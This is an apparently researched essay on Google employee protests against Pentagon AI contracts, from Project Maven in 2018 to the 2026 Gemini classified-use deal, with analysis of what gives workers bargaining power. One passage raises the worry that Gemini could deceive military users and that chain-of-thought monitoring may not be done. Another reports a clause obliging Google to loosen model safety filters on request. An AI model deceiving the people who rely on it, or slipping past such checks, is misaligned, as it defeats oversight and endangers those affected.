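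The Pentagon had never depended on one company for Project Maven, so it is a little misleading to say that another company replaced Google. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts that Palantir and Anduril "took over", because public records do not make clear what work Amazon and Microsoft continued to do. According to leaked Google emails from 2017, Amazon already had some Maven workloads. Palantir began building a display platform for the project in 2018, while Google was still under contract.

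Palantir's platform became the Maven Smart System, which brings video, satellite images and other intelligence onto one map and lets an officer choose a target and order a strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that the system become a "program of record", with an established place in the Pentagon's budget. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

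Google's withdrawal may have delayed the project. Kraus calls it a major setback, and one member of the Maven team blamed the delay for the deaths of ten civilians in a 2021 American drone strike in Kabul. Maven played no part in the strike, but the team member argued that, without the delay, better AI on the drone's camera feed would have saved the civilians. Nobody can check this, and more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But refusing to build a military tool can also harm people, and the Google protesters had no reliable way to estimate how many.

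Microsoft employees tried to answer the objection that another company will take the work they refuse. In an open letter against Microsoft's bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract, quoted in Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, they asked workers at whichever company took the contract to refuse it too. The reasoning is sound, but the plan works only if protests succeed at every capable supplier, including companies such as Palantir and Anduril that people join knowing they sell to the military. Microsoft bid anyway and won JEDI in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled the contract two years later.

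### Why Google gave way

Greene's own explanation supports the view that the protest ended the contract. Three people at the 1 June meeting told Gizmodo she had said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today, because the backlash had been "terrible for the company". The Gizmodo report, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), adds that Greene said Google had made the deal when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. The sales team's emails show that Google had expected Maven to grow, so without a backlash it would probably have tried to renew.

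"Backlash" could mean either the petition or the press coverage, though. Executives were worried about press coverage long before most employees had heard of Maven. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the contract was "red meat to the media" and urged them to protect the company's image. Black expected the news to get out eventually and wanted to release it on Google's terms. Conger, who covered the story for Gizmodo, told PBS News Hour that the executives' emails focused much more on public perception than on the ethics of the decision.

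The order of events suggests that publicity mattered. Employees complained privately for several months without result, but Google gave way within three months of the first press report. The number of objectors also grew enormously in those three months, so the timing does not show how much of the effect was due to the press and how much to the petition. Employees gave reporters the story, and the reporters uncovered facts about the contract that made more employees angry.

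The contract's small size made the decision easier. Alphabet took in about $111 billion in 2017, so $15 million was a little over an hour's revenue. Google could also let the contract expire rather than break it. Giving up the business that Maven was supposed to lead to would have cost far more, and Google did not do that in June. According to The Intercept, it made no commitment to forgo other military AI contracts, and it stayed in the running for JEDI until October.

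Most likely, the protest was necessary but would have failed without the press, and it ended a contract that Google could easily afford to lose. Still, staff stopped work that managers wanted to continue, which the flood-insurance engineer and most of the others Widder and colleagues interviewed could not do. It is much less clear whether a similar protest would end a bigger contract.

### How long the pledge lasted

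On 8 October 2018, Google announced that it would not bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. This looked like an early sign that the Maven protest's influence would carry over to other military contracts. Google said that it could not be sure JEDI would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the work required government certifications it lacked.

Security certifications were a serious obstacle. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, Firstpost reported. Google also objected to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company, which many competitors expected to be Amazon. If there had been several winners, a Google representative said, "we would have submitted a compelling solution for portions of it" (*Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing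 race*, a Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review). The remark suggests that Google's principles did not rule out the work itself.

Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, noted that it was unclear why Google had waited until four days before the deadline to withdraw. Some people also wondered how the same principles allowed the company to keep developing Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. Google may well have been presenting its exit from a competition it expected to lose as a matter of principle. The principles might still have been decisive, but JEDI is weak evidence that they could stop Google from pursuing a contract it was likely to win.

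On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, ending a pledge that had lasted six years and eight months. All four items were still on its website on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

Google defended the change in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that Tiku and De Vynck attribute to Demis Hassabis and another senior executive. The two executives wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published their own principles. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the list with a promise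 to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to judge specific work by whether its benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

Part of this is reasonable. A promise not to design weapons made more sense for custom image-recognition software than for a general model that customers can use for almost anything. Google had also said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. But the technology's versatility is also a reason to set tighter limits on how customers use it, and Google instead replaced a short list of prohibitions with its own case-by-case judgment.

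Critics made much the same complaint. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Human Rights Watch called the shift "stark", as Data Center Dynamics reported. Amnesty International (2025) urged governments to pass binding rules and not let the "facade of self-regulation" distract them. The AFP story in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing does not prove a political motive, but Google had more to gain from military work by then, and in 2026 it signed a classified contract with the Pentagon.

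### Measured against a regulator's tasks

The protesters were most effective as monitors. They found a contract that Google had tried to hide and worked out that it was larger and more military than executives admitted. They could do this because Google was unusually open with its own staff. Once the work moved to other companies, they could see no more of it than anyone else. According to Kraus, Manson's book relies on hundreds of interviews, partly because the Pentagon keeps Maven's budget classified and has for years exempted the project from reporters' freedom-of-information requests.

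Google's staff in effect withheld permission for one project at one company. They could only remove one supplier, and the Pentagon kept buying this kind of software. A government that wanted to stop the military from using it could have banned the military from buying any.

Google received bad publicity and lost its employees' trust, and Greene gave the backlash as a reason for dropping the contract. But the backlash was a response to Google taking the work at all, and no rule determined how severe it would be. A company with less of a reputation to protect could have done the same thing and suffered almost no harm.

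Google opened its meetings on Maven to any employee who wanted to comment, but this did not make the company accountable to the public, since neither American voters nor the people the drones were filming were invited.

The AI Principles were the protest's most ambitious result, because they were supposed to govern every later project. For more than six years, employees had a written standard to cite when they objected. But Google wrote that standard, and its own reviewers decided what the principles allowed. A regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission ordinarily has to consult the public before it drops a rule, but Google could drop one of its principles without doing so.

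## Google's 2026 Pentagon contract: why a similar protest failed

On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Hundreds of employees had asked Sundar Pichai to refuse, much as the Maven protesters had in 2018, but this time Google kept the contract. The 2026 protesters were in a weaker position because Google had deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance the year before, leaving them no company rule to cite, and because the Pentagon had just shown that it would punish a supplier that refused.

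### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. AI companies normally restrict how customers may use their models. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. These terms let the government use a model for any purpose the law allows.

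Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already loosened its rules for national security customers. It still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which relies on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to drop the prohibitions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

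Until then the government had used that label only for foreign companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Officials said they did not want to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, but would not let a private company have the final say. They had a point, since Amodei, unlike a government, cannot be voted out. But the law permits a lot. Legal experts told Fortune's Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice would be mass surveillance of Americans.

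Anthropic sued twice, with mixed results. Judge Lin, of a federal court in California, called the Pentagon's label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had punished the company for its speech. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision conflicted with the California court's ruling on a parallel designation, and that the panel had given the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court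 would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The case matters to employees at every other AI company. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands if the panel's ruling stands. Google's executives had to weigh that risk from late February, months before the appeals court ruled.

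### Alex Turner's campaign

Alex Turner worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In January, officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He campaigned about those sales, and by late February he was also trying to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, which Turner published in July, is the fullest account of what he did.

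Google had already ignored a large petition about its Homeland Security contracts, and Turner doubted that a strike or even a hundred resignations by research engineers would move Pichai. He thought a handful of people whom Google could hardly replace might do better, and he settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, as had Demis Hassabis and DeepMind itself. Turner wanted Dean to tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed the contract.

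Turner first tried to show Dean that colleagues would back him. On 26 February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising through its large internal channels, so he noted who had responded and contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people at DeepMind and in Google's research division had signed a petition asking Dean to take up their cause.

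Dean did act publicly on 9 March, when he signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised the brief, in which AI professionals told the court in their own names that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. Researchers at OpenAI signed, as did eighteen people from DeepMind, eight of whom Turner had recruited. Turner also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief on the company's behalf. Google did not file one, though Microsoft did.

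The New York Times reported on the petition and the brief, but most of what Turner says happened in private rests on his word alone. He says that, at Dean's suggestion, he emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and got no reply. By his account, senior managers told him throughout March that Google's leaders shared his worries and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, but as far as he could tell, it persuaded none of the managers.

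He also spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal body to review such contracts. Dean had lunch with him on 17 March but did not take up the suggestion to lead this body. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed. On 1 April he sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would hear nothing for months. When he asked the senior staff to decide whether Hassabis should look at the proposal again, they did not answer. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about.

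Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks such a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. That inference is shaky, because the Pentagon was refusing limits from everyone and Dean might have made the threat and failed. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could stop a contract is still untested.

Outside support was weaker than in 2018, when hundreds of academics backed the Maven protesters. At a conference in Paris in February, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to speak up. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Russell promised from the stage to poll members of his AI ethics association about a statement against government coercion of AI companies, but that neither the poll nor the statement ever appeared.

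### A letter on the day of the signing

The more familiar protest came in late April, when employees wrote an open letter to Pichai. More than 580 people signed, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Other outlets soon reported more than 600. Most of the signatories worked with Google's AI systems, and they wrote that their "proximity to this technology" gave them a responsibility to prevent its most dangerous uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026). They were claiming a say based on what Nedzhvetskaya and Tan call proximate knowledge.

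They asked Google to turn down all classified work, arguing that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This was a much broader demand than Turner's, which would have allowed uses such as missile defence. Turner signed anyway because he thought it drew the line in the wrong place but was better than having no line.

The letter had almost no time to change Google's decision. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared on Monday 27 April. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a group chat on Signal.

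The Maven protesters had luckier timing. They were fighting the renewal of a contract that still had a year to run, so embarrassing stories and new signatures could still affect Google's decision. By the time most employees heard about the 2026 agreement, they could stop it only by getting Google to break its commitment to the Pentagon.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the 2026 letter had grown to about a thousand signatures by early May. Alphabet had roughly 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, so about one in 190 had signed, compared with about one in 20 for the Maven letter. Many employees who did not sign had never heard of the letter or the deal, so the low share does not mean that they approved.

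### What Google signed

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from a report by The Information, a technology publication. Reuters could not verify the report, but a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner. The agreement amended an existing Google contract.

Under the reported terms, Google and the Pentagon agreed that Gemini was not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States and "should not be used for" it. They said the same about autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, if people lack appropriate oversight and control. The terms gave Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and Google promised to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

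The experts Nolan consulted thought "should not" placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI, read the clause on filters as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that kept the government from doing something lawful. That clause may matter more than the wording about weapons. Google's staff cannot watch what happens on a classified network, but a model that refuses certain requests will refuse them whether or not anyone is watching. Under Bullock's reading, the government can require Google to remove those refusals.

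Turner also worried that the military might not be able to check whether Gemini was deceiving its users, a hazard that few people outside an AI company would think of. One way to catch such deception is to read the model's "chain of thought", the working notes it produces before it answers. Turner expected any serious argument for Gemini's safety to rely heavily on people checking those notes. He guessed that Google would install the model on servers inside a sealed military network. In that case the military would need its own trained people to do the checking, and he doubted that it would have them.

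Google defended the deal in general terms. Its spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company was proud to support national security and listed uses such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and vehicle fleet maintenance. The spokesperson said it was responsible to provide access to Google's commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms". Google said it remained committed to a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In an internal memo, management told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

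"Industry-standard" is a fair description, but only because OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms in the previous two months. A better argument for Google was that the Pentagon could already get models from those two companies, so a refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits, but he thinks Google should then have turned down the contract.

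Management relied on internal review for oversight. According to Turner, Hassabis wanted staff to trust DeepMind's review process and maintained that the company's principles had not changed, although he had announced their revision himself. The revised principles require weighing benefits against risks. Reviewers can do this for a single project with a stated purpose, but it is hard to see how they could do it for every lawful use of a general-purpose model when the customer keeps those uses secret.

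### What the protest did achieve

The protest had some effect on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March, in a passage Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after its employees protested. A former official said the signatures of Google researchers on the Anthropic brief added to the concern, and some people in the administration feared that Google might back out again. Turner, who introduced Dean and nearly half of the other Google signatories to the brief, takes some credit for this.

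The 2018 protest still worried Pentagon officials eight years later, so its effect outlasted that of the AI Principles. That worry delayed the deal at most, and it could also work against the staff. A customer who fears that a supplier's employees will veto a contract may insist on firmer terms, and a company that wants the business has a reason to show that its employees have no veto. Nobody outside the talks knows whether this influenced what Google signed.

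Google also reportedly stopped bidding for a military drone contract after an ethics review. Turner counts this in the company's favour, as evidence that its reviewers can sometimes stop a project. It is unclear whether the protest influenced the decision. Reviewers can tell what a drone bid is for, but an officer can ask Gemini to help choose a target without first sending Google a proposal.

### Who left, and why

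A few employees resigned over the contract. Turner left on 9 June without another job. The same week, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director was leaving over the company's Pentagon contracts. Turner identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security. In July, Turner wrote that he knew of nobody else who had left because of the contract.

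Sofia Liguori's resignation followed in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI that would route power more efficiently through the electrical grid. The day after news of the Pentagon contract broke, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm.

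Dean's departure was a much bigger loss to Google. It became public on 5 August, minutes after the company announced that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind and become its chairman. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. There are other possible explanations. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a laboratory that had missed three release dates for one model and was losing famous researchers to competitors. Employees attributed the departures to aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind and the hope of getting rich when a rival went public.

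Even if Dean did leave over the contract, he has not said so publicly. Hirschman's point about exit applies here, since outsiders can only guess at his reason and Google does not have to answer an objection he has not made. The three who explained their resignations made their reasons clear, but Google could replace them more easily than Dean. Google had also signed the contract before any of the three resigned, so they could no longer threaten to leave if it signed.

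Some employees who stayed tried a different approach, and a group of DeepMind staff in London launched a union bid in May.

### OpenAI's deal and its revision

OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two prohibitions and said its contract protected them too, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Nolan reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

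OpenAI seems to have gotten better terms than Google. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Bullock thought OpenAI's contract contained some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, which Google's lacked. But he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract and that other clauses could undermine the guarantee. It is also unclear which of these terms came from the renegotiation.

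OpenAI's revision is the closest thing in 2026 to a repeat of Maven, and it is just as hard to say what caused it, because staff and customers objected at the same time. The customers plausibly mattered more, since OpenAI depends heavily on paying chatbot users, who can switch to a competitor in minutes. Anthropic was an obvious alternative because it had just publicly refused the Pentagon. Staff opposition would have made it harder for Altman to wait for the anger to pass.

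Google faced less of this outside pressure. Gemini is one product of a company that earns most of its money from advertising, and by April an "any lawful use" deal was no longer surprising. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan it was disappointing that Google's deal had drawn less debate than OpenAI's, given that Google's terms looked weaker. The DeepMind researcher suspected that Google hoped people had moved on.

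### What staff pressure explains

Researchers at both Google and OpenAI signed the brief for Anthropic, so both companies had employees willing to oppose the Pentagon's demand under their own names. Staff at neither company persuaded management to refuse, and both signed contracts with the Pentagon. The difference between those contracts is probably due more to OpenAI's customers than to its employees.

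At Anthropic the question hardly arose, because the leadership refused. Amodei may have refused because he knew many of his employees would be furious if he agreed, or he may have refused regardless. The public events do not show which. Either way, staff did not force the decision on unwilling managers, so it should not be counted as a success for internal dissent.

Anthropic's experience made dissent harder elsewhere. When Google gave up Maven in 2018, it lost a small contract and some goodwill at the Pentagon. In 2026 Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors would have to stop using Claude, even for non-military work. He retreated from that, but the threat alone could have scared off business customers. Google sells cloud computing to many of the same kinds of company, and the government was also pursuing it over its monopolies. Google had to weigh the protest's thousand signatures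 against these risks.

The threat only partly explains Google's decision. By Turner's reckoning, the Pentagon's deadline for contractors to accept the new terms was 8 July, so Google signed with more than two months to spare. If OpenAI's published terms mean what they appear to mean, the Pentagon was willing to accept somewhat tighter limits than it got from Google. Google's executives could have held out for at least those limits if they had wanted to satisfy their staff. They seem to have wanted the business, and nobody with power over them was asking for tighter limits.

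By early May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, which further weakened the staff's case. Turner believes that Google could have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown some independence earlier. That might have worked, but xAI would still have sold its models to the Pentagon, and managers at three competing companies would have had to trust one another within a few days.

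A law would not have required that trust. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a "five-second rule", which would guarantee the human operator of an AI weapon at least a few seconds to think before approving a strike. The rule would bind the Pentagon itself, whichever company's model it used. Axios reported at the time that Congress was far from passing any safeguards on military AI, and Hegseth's department continued to set its own terms.

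## What gives employees bargaining power

Google employees petitioned against a Pentagon contract in 2018 and again in 2026, and management gave way only the first time. Belfield, writing between the two protests, argued that AI activism had early successes because the people who built AI shared a coherent culture and companies could not easily replace them.

### Belfield's two conditions

AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and had strong norms of responsibility, so an employee with doubts about a contract could expect colleagues to share them. AI workers also seemed unusually willing to quit. In a small survey of British tech workers that Belfield cites, 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

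Those departures were expensive because talent was scarce. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, and a specialist with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Belfield also thought that a company selling to the public, such as Google, was more sensitive to public opinion than Palantir, which relies more on large clients.

Employees could lose these advantages. Universities were training more people, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might not share the culture. Employers already had some advantages, since few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

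The two conditions fit the Maven protest well but only partly explain the defeat in 2026. A much smaller share of Alphabet's employees signed the second letter, which may mean the shared culture had weakened, although many employees had never heard of the letter. AI companies were still competing fiercely for leading researchers. The biggest change, which neither condition covers, was in what Google stood to lose by agreeing with its staff.

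An appendix to Belfield's paper treats employees, managers and the US government as "veto players", parties whose agreement is necessary for any change. It argues that all three would have to agree before American AI companies generally worked on autonomous weapons. In 2026 Google's managers and the Pentagon made a deal without the employees' agreement, so the employees did not have a veto.

### When management gives way

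Managers facing a protest have to weigh the cost of ignoring their staff against the cost of agreeing with them. Roughly, they give way when

(N × p × c) + R > V + G

- N is the number of employees who might leave over the project.
- p is the probability that each of them does leave.
- c is what it costs the company to lose each one.
- R is the damage to the company's reputation if it goes ahead.
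- V is the value of the project, including later business it might bring.
- G is the expected penalty from the customer or government if the company backs out, meaning the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

A shared culture raises N and p. Scarce talent raises c, and it also raises p because people leave more readily when they can find another job. Belfield's two conditions do not cover V and G.

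The figures in this table are invented, and they only show how the terms interact.

| | Small contract, tight labour market | Strategic contract, government that punishes refusal | The same strategic contract, five key researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who might leave (N) | 400 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Probability that each leaves (p) | 10% | 2% | 50% |
| Cost of losing each (c) | $1 million | $0.5 million | $400 million |
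| Expected cost of departures | $40 million | $10 million | $1,000 million |
| Reputational cost (R) | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Total cost of ignoring staff | $60 million | $50 million | $1,040 million |
| Value of the project (V) | $40 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Expected penalty (G) | $5 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Total cost of giving way | $45 million | $800 million | $800 million |
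| Result | Management gives way | Management keeps the contract | Management gives way |

The staff narrowly win the first dispute. If jobs become harder to find and each person's chance of leaving falls from 10% to 5%, the cost of ignoring them drops to $40 million and management keeps the contract.

The second dispute is lopsided. Even if all 1,000 employees left, the company would lose $540 million, which is less than $800 million. The outcome would be the same without the government's threat, because the contract would still be worth $300 million, while ignoring the staff would cost $50 million.

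Potential departures add to employees' bargaining power only if management could prevent them by giving way, since people who would leave anyway are lost whatever management decides. Unhappiness is also a poor guide to how many will leave. In 2020, Facebook left up a post by President Trump that many employees thought incited violence. Staff confidence in the company's leadership fell from 75% to 47% within weeks, but Facebook still did not take the post down.

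Managers have to guess at every term, so the effect of a threat can depend more on whether they believe it than on whether employees mean it. Some executives also care about things other than money. An executive who thinks the military needs the company's help will value the contract more than the accountants do.

### A few researchers or a thousand signatures

In the table's last column, five people achieve what a thousand could not. The $400 million represents what the company might lose, rather than their salary, if a flagship model came out months late because the people who knew how to train it had left. That is a large amount to attribute to one person, but Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million in 2025.

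The result depends on how likely managers think the five are to leave. If they put the chance at 30% each instead of 50%, the cost of ignoring them falls to $640 million and the company keeps the contract. Alex Turner's plan to have Jeff Dean threaten to leave Google carried the same risk that managers would doubt the threat.

Union organisers have long looked for small groups of workers who can halt production. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, describe one at a Smithfield Foods pork factory. Workers in the livestock department halted the production line and backed up traffic on a major motorway by refusing to let hogs off the trucks, without anyone having to organise the whole factory first.

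In 2018, a group of influential cloud engineers at Google, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused to build an air gap that would physically separate government data from other customers' data. Google needed it to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure government contracts. The refusal may help explain why Google lacked some of the security certifications for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. But the air gap was not very difficult to build, and Google could easily have found other engineers to do it. The nine had power mainly because managers did not want to alienate engineers whom their colleagues respected.

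Most software engineers can't stop production as the livestock workers could. Belfield expected management to struggle to outlast a dispute, because tech products need constant maintenance. Boag and colleagues are more doubtful, because a company suffers no immediate harm when its engineers stop fixing bugs. For example, the New York Times Tech Guild, a union of the newspaper's technical staff, held a well-organised strike on Election Day that did not disrupt operations, according to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026).

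### What studies of tech protests have found

Boag and colleagues used Collective Action in Tech, an online archive of about 500 entries, mostly from news reports. From the entries up to 2021 that concerned ethics, they identified 150 actions and sorted them using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of nonviolent tactics. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the actions, and protest strikes only 11. The archive contained no strikes by a majority of a company's workers.

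They also noticed that public pressure became less effective over time. In 2017 and 2018, vocal minorities of 1% to 3% of a company's workers won some campaigns through public pressure alone, but companies then learned that they could wait out a round of bad press. In the inequality's terms, managers at first overestimated R and later corrected the mistake. In 2019, hundreds of employees at GitHub, a site where programmers share code, asked the company to drop a contract with the US immigration agency ICE. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub kept the contract.

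This explanation is plausible, but Boag and colleagues worked from outside the companies. They could not calculate a success rate because the archive often omits the number of participants and lists individual actions rather than whole campaigns.

Companies also adapted in ways that made protest harder. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, points to retaliation against activists and contract clauses that stop a company from cancelling because of pressure from its workers. These clauses, agreed before any protest begins, raise the penalty for giving in to one. As for retaliation, OnLabor's *tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power* describes how Google fired three employees who had campaigned against its contracts with the US border agency. The acting head of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that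 enforces labour law, said the firings had "arguably violated" the law.

Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, including individual ones such as resignations. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22% of the actions, and lawsuits 16%. The most common cause was working conditions, including pay, at 28%. War and Palestine together accounted for 14%. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, though Abdalla cautions that the decline may reflect less newspaper coverage rather than fewer actions.

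Abdalla thinks the movement needs a "radical flank", a group whose larger demands and harsher tactics make the moderates seem reasonable to deal with. Abdalla asked activists who were current or recent employees of the two companies to compare 37 tactics. They generally thought riskier tactics had more impact, and they ranked violence, which included sabotage, highest for both risk and impact. Only five people finished a full set of comparisons, and the rankings reflect activists' beliefs rather than evidence of what has worked.

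Abdalla acknowledges that research on radical flanks in other movements is mixed. A radical flank need not be violent. A disruptive protest may increase the damage to a company's reputation, but it also gives managers a reason to fire the protesters and can put off colleagues who might have joined them. Sabotage would also make it hard for engineers at an AI company to claim that they are protecting the public from unsafe systems.

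In *Unlikely Organizers*, Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025) used regression analysis to show that labour activism, over matters such as pay, was more likely at a company six months to a year after employees there had protested over social issues. They suggest that protesting together creates solidarity among employees and brings them into conflict with management, which leads some of them to organise as workers. Bad managers could also explain this pattern by provoking both kinds of protest. If the solidarity and conflict explanation is right, a petition that changes nothing may still strengthen the next campaign, even if that campaign is about pay and not about what the company builds.

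*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces. One company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks after learning of union activity. Another offered every employee a buyout after layoffs. Most of the staff took it, including the remaining organisers, and the union dissolved. The researchers recruited partly through an activist network and an organising conference, so they mostly heard from people who were already committed.

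These studies are less independent of one another than they look. Tarnoff, Sum, Mazo and Tan all help to maintain the archive that Boag and colleagues used. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, observes that resistance by AI workers seems to have lessened, but relies partly on Abdalla for this. The researchers' sympathy for tech activism does not make their findings wrong, but no similarly strong sceptic seems to have counted the same events.

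### How famous cases distort the picture

A few protests get much of the attention. In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, Anonymous and Chau matched 477 actions from the same archive to discussions on Hacker News, a website popular with programmers. The top ten actions drew 47% of nearly 59,000 comments, and all ten took place in the United States. Actions by white-collar workers drew 4.5 times as many comments as those involving blue-collar, contract or gig workers.

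Bad publicity is one of the pressures that make managers give way, so the protests people have heard of are disproportionately the ones that had a good chance of working. Suppose employees run 100 campaigns. Ten become famous and five of those succeed, but only five of the other 90 do. Anyone who judges by the famous campaigns will put the success rate at 50%, when it is 10%.

Some successes also go unrecorded, such as when a manager drops a plan after two engineers object over lunch. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than it appears from news coverage.

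### Five disputes

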